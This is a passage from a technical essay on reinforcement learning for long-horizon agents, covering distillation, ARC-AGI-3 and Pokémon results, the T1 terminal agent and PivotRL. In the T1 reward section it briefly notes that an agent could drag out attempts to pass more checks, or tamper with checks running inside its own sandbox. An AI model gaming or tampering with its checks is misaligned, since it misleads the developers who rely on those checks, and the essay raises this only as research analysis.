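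This was a small RL run. Each training step used a batch of 32, with eight attempts per question, so the run contained 15,360 episodes if the batch size counts questions, or 1,920 if it counts episodes. Either total is around 1% or less of the episodes in VPT's RL stage. The finished agent scored about 44% on BrowseComp with a limit of 100 steps.

Chen and colleagues do not report a score after imitation alone, so we can't tell how much the RL run added. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 40.1% on the same test, slightly less than the agent trained to imitate it. RL could explain the difference, but so could the selection of short, correct transcripts or the agent's harness, which runs several searches at once.

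The harness also shows why it matters whether horizon is measured in steps or tool calls. On BrowseComp, Chen and colleagues' agent averaged 60 steps, compared with 206 for MiroThinker, a similar open agent that makes one tool call per step. But Chen and colleagues' agent made 3.5 calls per step, or about 211 in total, so its episodes were about as long as MiroThinker's in tool calls.

Raising the limit from 100 steps to 300 increased the score to 48.6%, with no further training. The median successful attempt did not get noticeably longer, while most failed attempts ran until they hit the limit. The extra steps mainly gave the agent more chances on hard questions. A developer who raised an agent's step limit while training it with RL could easily credit this gain to the training.

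### Who paid for the reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output. The teachers in these two projects had already been trained with RL. OpenAI used RL to train GPT-OSS-120B to reason and use tools, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 also had extensive RL. Their transcripts show what they learned, such as when to abandon a lead or recheck a date, and the student can copy these habits without having to discover them.

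Suppose a teacher's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours and a student's imitation training took 64. The student's developer can truthfully report an RL share of zero because the teacher's developer ran the RL, but RL accounts for more than 99.9% of the total GPU-hours behind the student's ability to search. If a thousand students learn from the same teacher, its RL comes to 100 GPU-hours per student, so distillation can save the field a great deal of compute. But distillation doesn't show that anyone could have produced the first capable agent without RL.

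OpenResearcher supports the narrower conclusion that a developer with access to a good teacher may not need any RL to get a useful browsing agent. This is less helpful to a company trying to build the best agent in the world, because it has no better agent to copy. The company could still train on its own model's rare successes, but collecting them would take many failed attempts, as in RL.

Distillation also leaves open what kind of RL the teacher needed. If GPT-OSS-120B learned only from short problems and can still produce good transcripts with 100 tool calls, OpenResearcher is evidence that RL on long tasks is unnecessary. If it was trained on long searches, the student benefited indirectly from RL on long tasks. OpenAI has not published enough about the teacher's training to tell which is true. Experiments that divide a fixed budget between imitation and RL can show what a student needs,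 but when the demonstrations come from a teacher whose training is undisclosed, they can't show what RL the teacher needed.

A cleaner test would use demonstrations from people, as WebGPT did, or from a model that had never had RL. At WebGPT's rate of 15 minutes each, 55,000 human demonstrations would take 13,750 hours, and searches with 100 tool calls would take much longer. A model without RL could make attempts with little human time, but if it rarely succeeded on long searches, most of the transcripts would be useless as demonstrations.

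## General language models that play games

Moonshot AI and OpenAI tested their research agents on the same kind of task they had trained them on. By contrast, people have tested general language models on games for which no developer has reported any dedicated RL. In 2025, one such model needed hundreds of hours and a lot of outside help to finish Pokémon. By November 2026, the best ones could finish nearly every game in a set designed to be unfamiliar. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from RL, because harnesses also improved and developers have disclosed little about the training.

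### Finishing Pokémon with help

In Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game from 1996, the player explores a large world, trains creatures for battle and collects eight badges before facing a final series of opponents. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two public livestreams of language models playing this generation of the game. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran the Claude stream, and Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran the Gemini 2.5 Pro stream.

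Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only three Pokémon badges after more than 200,000 actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in about 106,500 actions over 816 hours, with what The Decoder called "significant technical support" (*Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*). A newer version of the model then finished in 36,801 actions and 406 hours.

These numbers are a poor guide to which model was better. Neither model could read the game's screens well, and Gemini's harness made up for this with more detailed text labels and a text map of the surrounding area, as the LessWrong post explains. Joel Z also kept changing the harness during the first run. The second run used a more developed harness and a newer model, so the reduction of 70,000 actions can't be credited to either alone.

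*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (Breunig, 2025) reports that Google analysed the Gemini run at length. Google found that the agent tended to repeat past actions once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, a finding Willison quotes. The model could find a single fact in a text of that length, but it made worse decisions with so much history in its context. Even in the faster run, it needed seven tries to beat the final opponents. After some defeats, it spent hours once again solving the cave that leads to them, although it could have flown straight back.

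Later models needed less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a harness that supplied only images. The model also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI does not say how many attempts either took.

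Pokémon tests whether a model can follow a partly remembered plan for tens of thousands of actions. It is a weak test of learning, because players have been writing guides to it for thirty years and a model can pick up the route through the game from pretraining.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark that removes most of this advantage. It contains 135 small games, designed to differ from existing ones, with no words, numbers or recognisable objects. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to work out that a container can be turned and dipped in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen.

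Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The levels are fairly short. In one game, the first takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50. The benchmark therefore tests learning more than the ability to carry out long tasks.

ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

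The score depends on how many actions the agent takes as well as how far it gets. For each level it completes, it earns

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. A cap slightly above 1 stops a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on three levels and fails the fourth therefore scores 40%, and one that takes twice as many actions on those three levels scores 10%. ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, which makes little difference because finishing at that limit would earn only 4% of the level's points.

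| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. It lists Astra at 99.95%, so the other recent scores probably also come from runs with the provider's own context management.

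Scores also depend on the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at release. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later relaxed the baseline, which is probably why the same model's score doubled.

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, with OpenAI's context management, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

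### How earlier models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that scored below 0.5%. Both usually noticed what a single action did but had trouble turning such observations into a theory of the game. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six actions how to turn the container and dip it, but never combined the two to copy the pattern.

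The models often misapplied knowledge from pretraining. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. For example, GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.

Success could also mislead them. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept its theory and never recovered. This is the same problem of misplaced credit, but here the model drew the wrong lesson within a single attempt, without any change to its weights.

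### What the harness adds

ARC Prize used a simple harness without tools to compare models rather than the engineering around them. OpenAI found that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

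OpenAI reran the same model on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarises older parts of the record instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this kind of change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark.

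When OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize tested it both ways at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Longer thinking helped a great deal in the standard harness, where the model had to work out much of the game again before every move, but made almost no difference once the model could keep its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning and good context management than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Oddly, scores in the standard harness fell when reasoning was raised from "none" to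 "low", perhaps because a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness does keep.

Training may have contributed substantially to the gain from context management. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so the standard harness ran them under conditions unlike their training. Nguyen and colleagues' agents did better with their earlier reasoning removed, but those models had probably trained mostly on single replies. In both cases, the better harness was the one that resembled the model's training. RL may well have taught GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to build on their earlier reasoning, which the standard harness prevented.

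A team at Duke University built a harness with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the models could perceive the games well enough but lacked a strategy, which the harness supplied for only some games.

Entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* have since reached 99% or more on the public games. One is a coding agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it, and uses it to plan. It scored 99.0% for $400. These scores are self-reported, and harness designers can study the public games first, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on new games.

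### What changed in the models

The harness can't account for the whole rise, because the scores of OpenAI's models in the standard harness rose from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 7.78% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% with Astra within about five months. The models themselves must have improved. Possible causes include better pretraining, more RL on general tasks such as programming, and RL on games that resemble the benchmark.

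OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing that would help choose between them. Its *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and major investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, without indicating how much each contributed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that pretraining alone was not enough. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, stayed low through years of growth in pretraining, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest models still did poorly on it if they answered without reasoning. Scores rose once OpenAI released the reasoning models o1 and o3, which it had trained with RL. But these puzzles are an easier kind of task, and better pretraining may still make later RL more effective.

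General RL is a plausible cause because the successful models treat the games somewhat like programming problems. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and planned moves in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote a maze solver and then added programs for combat and moving guards. Developers have trained models heavily on code, so these habits could have carried over to the games.

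Skill at static puzzles carries over less reliably to interactive games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet scored 72.44%. Sonnet evidently has an ability that the puzzles don't measure, unless a difference in harness explains the gap. That ability could come from RL on long tasks in general or on games in particular.

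A developer could train for this benchmark fairly easily by generating thousands of similar games, letting the model play them, and rewarding it for winning. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not the developers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct code numbers for the puzzles' colours, although the prompt had not mentioned them. To make such training less useful, ARC Prize made the private games different from the 25 public ones. A model trained on a wide enough range of invented games might still have an advantage.

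The suspicion is strongest for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format had become public. It scored twenty times as high as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic has not explained the gain and that ARC Prize attributes it to better logical reasoning. The article also reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

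A developer could settle much of this by running the pre-RL model in the final harness and by repeating the RL without any games. Until someone does, the results support only the conclusion that a frontier model no longer needs RL on a particular game to learn it in a single session. They do not show that it needs little RL overall, because Astra may have had a very large amount on other tasks. They also do not show whether Astra's RL added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

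### Models trained on games

Other developers have openly trained models on games. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used RL over many turns to train UI-TARS-2 (2025) to operate computers and play games through the screen. ByteDance reported that the model averaged about 60% of human performance across 15 games. On a separate set of games, LMGame-Bench, it was competitive with OpenAI's o3.

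ByteDance's Game-TARS, also from 2025, emphasized further pretraining. The model trained on more than 500 billion tokens of recorded play and other data, with actions expressed as ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs. ByteDance reported that it had about twice the success rate of the previous best model on Minecraft tasks, and that it performed close to the level of first-time players in 3D web games it had not trained on.

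Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 on Gemini to follow instructions in 3D games. It first learned from human play. It could then practise in a new game without further human demonstrations, on tasks that Gemini set and scored. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2's skills carried over to games it had not trained on, so some of what a model learns from playing games seems to be general.

A much smaller system, StochasticGoose, learned by RL during the test itself. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it won ARC Prize's preview competition in August 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its simple image-processing network learned which actions would change the screen, so that it could explore without wasting moves. Its method was close to an efficient search, and both systems that ARC Prize calls the winners relied partly on chance to reach a winning combination.

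The ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon results don't show that general models can play games that require speed without being trained on them. Both are turn-based, or close to it, and wait while the model thinks. Gemini took about 40 seconds per action in its second Pokémon run, whereas VPT and AlphaStar chose actions more than once a second. AlphaStar's opponents could also keep playing while it chose an action.

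## T1: reinforcement learning for terminal tasks of 300 turns

The developers of the models that do best on ARC-AGI-3 have not published scores from before and after RL, but such scores exist for agents that work in a terminal. A terminal agent types commands into a text-based shell, reads the output and decides what to type next, for instance to find the change that broke a program and fix it. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent and several universities, reports results for one such agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. The starting model solved 43.8% of the tasks, and the score rose to 49.4% after imitation learning and 64.0% after RL.

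T1 can take more than 300 turns on a task, where a turn is one reply from the model and the terminal output that follows. But its training episodes were much shorter, and RL helped it much less on a benchmark of longer tasks.

### What each stage contributed

The starting model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them per token. Yang and colleagues call it the base model, but its developer had already trained it further after pretraining. The 43.8% therefore includes whatever that further training taught it about using tools, and T1's RL was added to that training.

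In the imitation stage of *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 models attempt synthetic tasks, then trained the models to reproduce the successful attempts, without using a stronger teacher.

| Stage | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.8% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| After imitation | 49.4% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
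| After RL | 64.0% | 38.0% | 27.9% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, RL contributed 14.6 of the 20.2 points gained. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which has 46 tasks that can require hundreds of interactions, it contributed 4.3 points, slightly less than imitation did. Points on the two benchmarks are not quite comparable, because the long-horizon one is scored by average partial credit instead of the share of tasks solved. RL raised the score by 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 18% on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench. Li, Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 27-billion-parameter model, which gained 8.2 points from RL on Terminal-Bench 2 and 4.0 on the long-horizon test.

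The 14.6-point gain may overstate what RL did. Yang and colleagues tested the model every ten updates on the same 89 tasks, each worth 1.1 points, and reported the best result. The limits on turns and context may also have differed between models. They describe a test limit of 60 turns, but also report that T1 averaged 94 turns and mention a ceiling of 500. In two case studies, the imitation model had 100 turns, while T1 had 500 and a larger context. If the main scores came from the same settings, some of the gain is due to the looser limits.

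T1's 64.0% is close to the 63.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored in the same harness, but only T1 had trained in it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.1% in Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.4 went from 54.8% in T1's harness to 77.3% in OpenAI's, a larger gain than T1 got from RL.

### Growing harder tasks from easier ones

RL needs many tasks that a program can check, and people charge hundreds or thousands of dollars to write one. Li, Shi and colleagues generated tasks for about five cents each, starting from 639 existing ones. In each round, a language model lengthened a task's reference solution, for example by adding a step that repairs a configuration file. The model then changed the environment, the checks and the instructions to match. The team kept the new task only if the longer solution passed the new checks in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computer that the harness creates for one attempt. The next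 round started from the accepted tasks.

Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks. The median reference solution grew from 40 commands in the first round to 244 in the last, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass@4 fell from 90% to 2.5%.

Yang and colleagues selected 15,000 of these tasks for T1. They used a language model to check the tasks for leaked tests, shortcuts, requirements missing from the instructions, and checks too weak to show that the task was done. The first audit accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and found 3,251 borderline. The team then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited those again. The three counts from the first audit add up to the 15,000 tasks selected for T1, so some of the rejected tasks may have stayed in the set after repair.

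### How much reinforcement learning T1 received

Yang and colleagues report three passes over the 15,000 tasks with one attempt per task, which would be 45,000 episodes. They also report that the best model came after 110 updates of 512 episodes each, or 56,320 episodes. The number of episodes was therefore probably between 45,000 and 56,000. Neither total includes another pass over about 14,600 other tasks to prepare the critic.

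The main run took a little over four days, at about 57 minutes per update. One batch of attempts takes "hundreds of sandbox-hours", according to the paper, so 110 batches would have taken tens of thousands.

The paper does not give the number of chips, so we can't directly calculate RL's share of compute. But the average episode grew from about 11,500 tokens to 18,000 during training, which suggests a total of nearly a billion tokens. Assuming pretraining used 10 trillion tokens, RL processed about one ten-thousandth as many. Each RL token takes several times as much compute as a pretraining token, because the agent has to generate it and the developer also trains a critic. Even so, T1's RL would use well under 1% as much compute as pretraining.

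Nearly half of the gain came in the first ten updates, or about 5,000 episodes, which brought the model to 56.2%. It stayed between 55% and 57% until the sixtieth update, then rose to 61.8% at the seventieth and 64.0% at the last. A developer who stopped after 50 updates would have concluded that more RL would not help.

### Short training episodes, long test attempts

Episodes averaged about 10 turns at the start of training and 21 at the end. The tasks require more commands than that, but an agent can send several in one turn. At test time, T1 averaged 94 turns, compared with 32 for the imitation model.

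This is some evidence that RL on fairly short episodes carries over to longer ones, which was the main point of disagreement over the tramway agent. In one test task, the agent had to build an old version of the graphics program POV-Ray, but the usual website no longer offered it. The imitation model correctly identified the problem but wasted half of its 100 turns, trying sources that didn't work until error pages filled its context. T1 switched to another server and finished in 65 turns, about three times the length of its average training episode.

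However, many of the extra turns achieved nothing. On six tasks that T1 failed, it used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 on the same tasks. Most of the improvement from RL was on tasks of medium difficulty, where the success rate rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks, it rose from 30% to 33%.

### Rewarding the number of checks passed

Many of the training tasks were too hard for the model to complete, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given it zero almost every time. Yang and colleagues instead used

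r = P / 20

where P is the number of checks that the final state of the sandbox passes. An agent that passes 10 of 20 checks gets 0.5, and one that passes 2 of 4 gets 0.1. Both have met half of the requirements, but the first has probably done more work, since Li, Shi and colleagues had tried to make each check represent a similar amount of it. The divisor stays at 20 for every task so that a given reward always means the same thing.

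This reward is dense but arrives only at the end of the episode, unlike VPT's rewards for each item in Minecraft. The median T1 task has four checks, so its reward has five possible values and conveys at most 2.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pass-or-fail reward.

Counting checks has its own problems. If the report on individual checks is missing, the reward falls back to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward for solving a task with four checks is then five times what it would be with a report. An agent may also prolong an attempt in order to pass a few more checks. The team saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably with a smaller model, although not with T1. Finally, the checks run in the sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing there detects tampering.

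### Spreading the credit

With only one attempt per task, there is no group of attempts to compare, so T1 uses PPO with a critic. The critic is as large as the agent and predicts the final reward from the episode so far. Under the team's settings, the credit for an action at point t reduces to

A_t = R − V_t

where R is the final reward and V_t is the critic's prediction just before the action. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 0.5. If the critic predicted 0.2 before the agent's fifth turn, the actions in that turn get a credit of 0.3. If it predicted 0.45 before the fortieth turn, by which time the agent had repaired the program, the actions there get only 0.05.

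This is better than giving every action the same credit, but it is still imprecise. A useless command in the fifth turn also gets 0.3, because the formula includes everything that went right afterwards.

A bad critic makes learning worse. Explained variance measures how good it is:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. When Yang and colleagues started a run with an untrained critic, it scored −33.6, so subtracting its predictions made the training signal about 35 times as noisy. The critic took roughly half the run to recover. For T1, they first trained the critic on a separate set of tasks, and its score then stayed between 0.71 and 0.86 for most of the run.

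### Training on what the model sampled

One system runs the agent during its attempts, and another updates its weights. PPO compares the probability of each token before and after an update, so both systems need the same record of what the agent did. In long tasks, their records can differ in two ways.

The first concerns tokens. The harness stores the agent's replies as text and converts the whole record back into tokens before each new turn. The model may have written "uninstall" as "un" and "install", while the conversion produces a single token. Training would then adjust the probability of a token the model never chose. Each turn adds another chance of this error, so it matters more in long episodes. The remedy, token-in-token-out, keeps the original tokens and trains on them. In a check of 1,402 samples, none of the tokens the model was trained on had changed.

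The two systems can also pick different experts. T1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers contains 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for every token. The two systems round numbers slightly differently, which can swap the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts if their scores are almost equal. Training then changes parameters that had no part in the action. Rollout routing replay records which experts the model used during the attempt and uses the same ones in training. It slows the attempts down by less than 3%.

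Together, the two fixes reduced the average gap in log-probability from 0.021 to 0.013, or from about 2% to about 1% of a token's probability. Some gap should remain, because the model changes a little with each update. Yang and colleagues do not report a matched run without the fixes, so we don't know how many of the 14.6 points depended on them.

### The runs that failed

T1 was the last of several attempts at large-scale RL on the same model:

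| Reward | Tasks | Started from | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 14,601 from another public set | Qwen3.5 | 47.2% after 30 updates |
| Checks passed | All 37,484 synthetic tasks | Imitation model | 59.9% after 70 updates |
| Checks passed | The selected 15,000 | Imitation model | 61.8% after 70 updates, 64.0% after 110 |

The first run never reached the imitation model's 49.4%. This fits the argument about sparse rewards but is weak evidence for it, because the run also used different tasks, an untrained critic and no routing replay, and started 5.6 points lower. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the reward separately. The other two runs differ mainly in their tasks and were only two points apart after 70 updates, so selecting the best tasks may have mattered less than training for longer.

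The team also tried GRPO on the selected tasks with the same reward. It scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates, while PPO had reached 56.2% after 10. Besides the problem of groups with identical rewards, making several attempts per task leaves fewer different tasks in each batch, and training on a group can't start until its slowest attempt has finished. These drawbacks grow with task length. But 20 updates is a short run, and PPO made little progress between its tenth and sixtieth updates.

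Three other problems had little to do with the choice of algorithm:

- In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, faster training made the critic more accurate but did not increase the agent's reward. A critic can't reveal progress that the checks don't measure.
- A wrong setting made 98.3% of attempts to summarise the agent's history fail in one run. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated it, and the average episode grew from 22 turns to 30.
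- To avoid waiting for slow episodes, the harness starts about 560 attempts and cancels the rest once 512 have finished. In one update it cancelled 48, and the hardest tasks are more likely to be among them.

The last problem removes the long episodes that the agent most needs to learn from, which may be one reason T1 improved less on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench.

### What imitating longer attempts can do

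The imitation stage added only 5.6 points to T1's score, but imitation can add many more with other data. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 2,852 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This raised the Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 13.85 points, nearly as much as T1 gained from RL.

The demonstrations averaged 53 turns, whereas the same teacher averaged only 11 on 300 of the tasks by Li, Shi and colleagues. To get longer demonstrations, Zou and colleagues had an independent agent try each new task and looked for work the set-up had already done. If the environment supplied the function the agent was supposed to write, they removed that function. They then extended the task with requirements that depended on the earlier results.

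Comparing T1 with an imitation model like this one might have shown a much smaller advantage for RL. However, the models differ in size, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the teacher, provides stronger training examples than the model's own successful attempts. As with OpenResearcher, part of the student's skill may come from the teacher's RL. The experiment also doesn't show whether RL after imitation would have added another 14 points.

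### PivotRL: practising one turn at a time

Most of the cost of end-to-end RL comes from running whole episodes. *PivotRL* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, describes a way to avoid this when a developer already has another agent's successful attempts. The method trains the model on single turns from the middle of those attempts.

In a recorded attempt at the tramway question, the expert agent finds at turn 30 that one bidder has merged with another firm, then searches the company register for the new name. PivotRL gives the model everything before that search and samples several possible next actions. A verifier accepts any that serve the same purpose as the expert's, even if the wording differs. If some pass and others fail, the turn is a pivot, and the model can learn from it. In the team's tests, 71% of randomly sampled turns were not pivots, and so were useless for GRPO.

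Before training, the method tries every recorded turn in this way and keeps those with mixed results and a low average reward. During training, it samples 16 actions at each pivot and rewards the acceptable ones without running the rest of the episode. For a simplified version of the method, the paper proves that the strength of the training signal at a turn is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half of the actions pass and 0.14 when 2% do.

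The team tested the method on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, training it separately for each kind of task:

| Test | Before training | Imitation | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| BrowseComp | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

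Imitation and PivotRL trained on the same recorded attempts, and PivotRL did better on three of the four tests. Across eight tests of other skills, covering mathematics, science, programming and language, imitation lowered the average score by 9.8 points, while PivotRL raised it by 0.2. After imitation on terminal tasks, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 86% to 22%.

### Does it match end-to-end reinforcement learning?

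PivotRL's claim to match end-to-end RL is based on SWE-bench Verified, where it reached 32.67% after about 133,000 turns of practice. End-to-end RL needed about 542,000 turns, or roughly 37,000 episodes, to reach the same score. PivotRL used about a quarter as many turns and took less than a fifth of the time on the same number of machines.

Imitation on the same data scored 37.40%, more than either method at that point, which seriously weakens the comparison. A developer with those recordings would have done better on this test without any RL. The comparison also shows only how quickly each method reaches 32.67%, PivotRL's best score, not how far end-to-end RL could go.

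The turn count also leaves out the search for pivots. PivotRL kept 87,718 turns for this test. If 71% of the recorded turns were useless here too, the team must have tried at least 300,000, with two or more samples per turn to tell whether results were mixed. That makes over 600,000 sampled actions, more than end-to-end RL used in total. Each probably took much less compute, because the verifier for this test only compared the name of the tool with the expert's choice, without running anything. A developer can also reuse the pivots in later runs. Still, the fourfold saving applies only to the training, and it excludes the work of producing the expert's attempts.

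The episodes in the end-to-end run had 12 to 25 turns. The saving might be larger at 300 turns, since longer episodes do not by themselves add to PivotRL's practice turns. But the method only puts the model in situations that the expert reached, and over 300 turns an agent is likely to make mistakes that the expert never made. For example, an expert that found the right POV-Ray server immediately would leave no record of being stuck, so the model would get no practice at getting unstuck.

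NVIDIA also used PivotRL to train a much larger model, Nemotron-3-Super, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 12.87% to 61.33% during the RL stage. That stage included other kinds of RL for reasoning and chat, so PivotRL's share of the gain is unknown.

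## Dividing a training budget between imitation and reinforcement learning

T1's developers used a single division between imitation and RL, so their results can't show whether a different one would have worked better. Finding out requires training many agents on the same tasks with different divisions, which is affordable only with fairly small models and short tasks. Researchers at ServiceNow, Mila and several Montreal universities did this for web agents in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025). Imitation followed by RL matched the best score of imitation alone with about 6 exaFLOPs of compute instead of about 11 (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations).

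### Switching to RL at different points

The student was Llama 3.1 8B, which could already follow instructions. A larger teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, attempted the training tasks, and the student learned to imitate the successful attempts. The team saved copies of the student at regular intervals during imitation training, then trained each copy further with GRPO, an RL algorithm. Starting from an early copy leaves more of the budget for RL, but the agent begins with less skill.

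The team used two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ contains simple tasks on a single web page, such as picking a date, which a good agent completes in 2 to 5 steps. WorkArena contains 33 tasks in business software, such as ordering a laptop, which take 3 to 10 steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on new versions of the training tasks and on tasks not used in training.

| Agent | MiniWoB++, new versions | MiniWoB++, unseen tasks | WorkArena, new versions | WorkArena, unseen tasks |
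|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| RL only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Imitation only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Teacher | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

On MiniWoB++, the student caught up with its teacher only after RL. Switching from imitation to RL early, but not at the very start, gave the best results. RL alone did worse than imitation alone on both benchmarks, and on new versions of the WorkArena tasks it achieved nothing.

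The case for adding RL is weaker on WorkArena. On unseen tasks, RL added 2.4 points to a score with a standard error of 2 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The trained agents never solved 14 of the 33 tasks. The team attributes this to the teacher's failures, which left the student without demonstrations, and to rewards too rare for RL to learn from. More compute for either stage would probably not have helped much on those tasks.

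The team repeated the experiment with a Qwen teacher and student and found a similar pattern. However, the Qwen student imitated its own successful attempts instead of using GRPO, because this made training more stable. It still improved from 57.0% to 65.0% on new versions of the MiniWoB++ tasks. Some of the benefit of the second stage may therefore come from training the student on its own attempts, regardless of the algorithm.

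### Splitting 11 exaFLOPs

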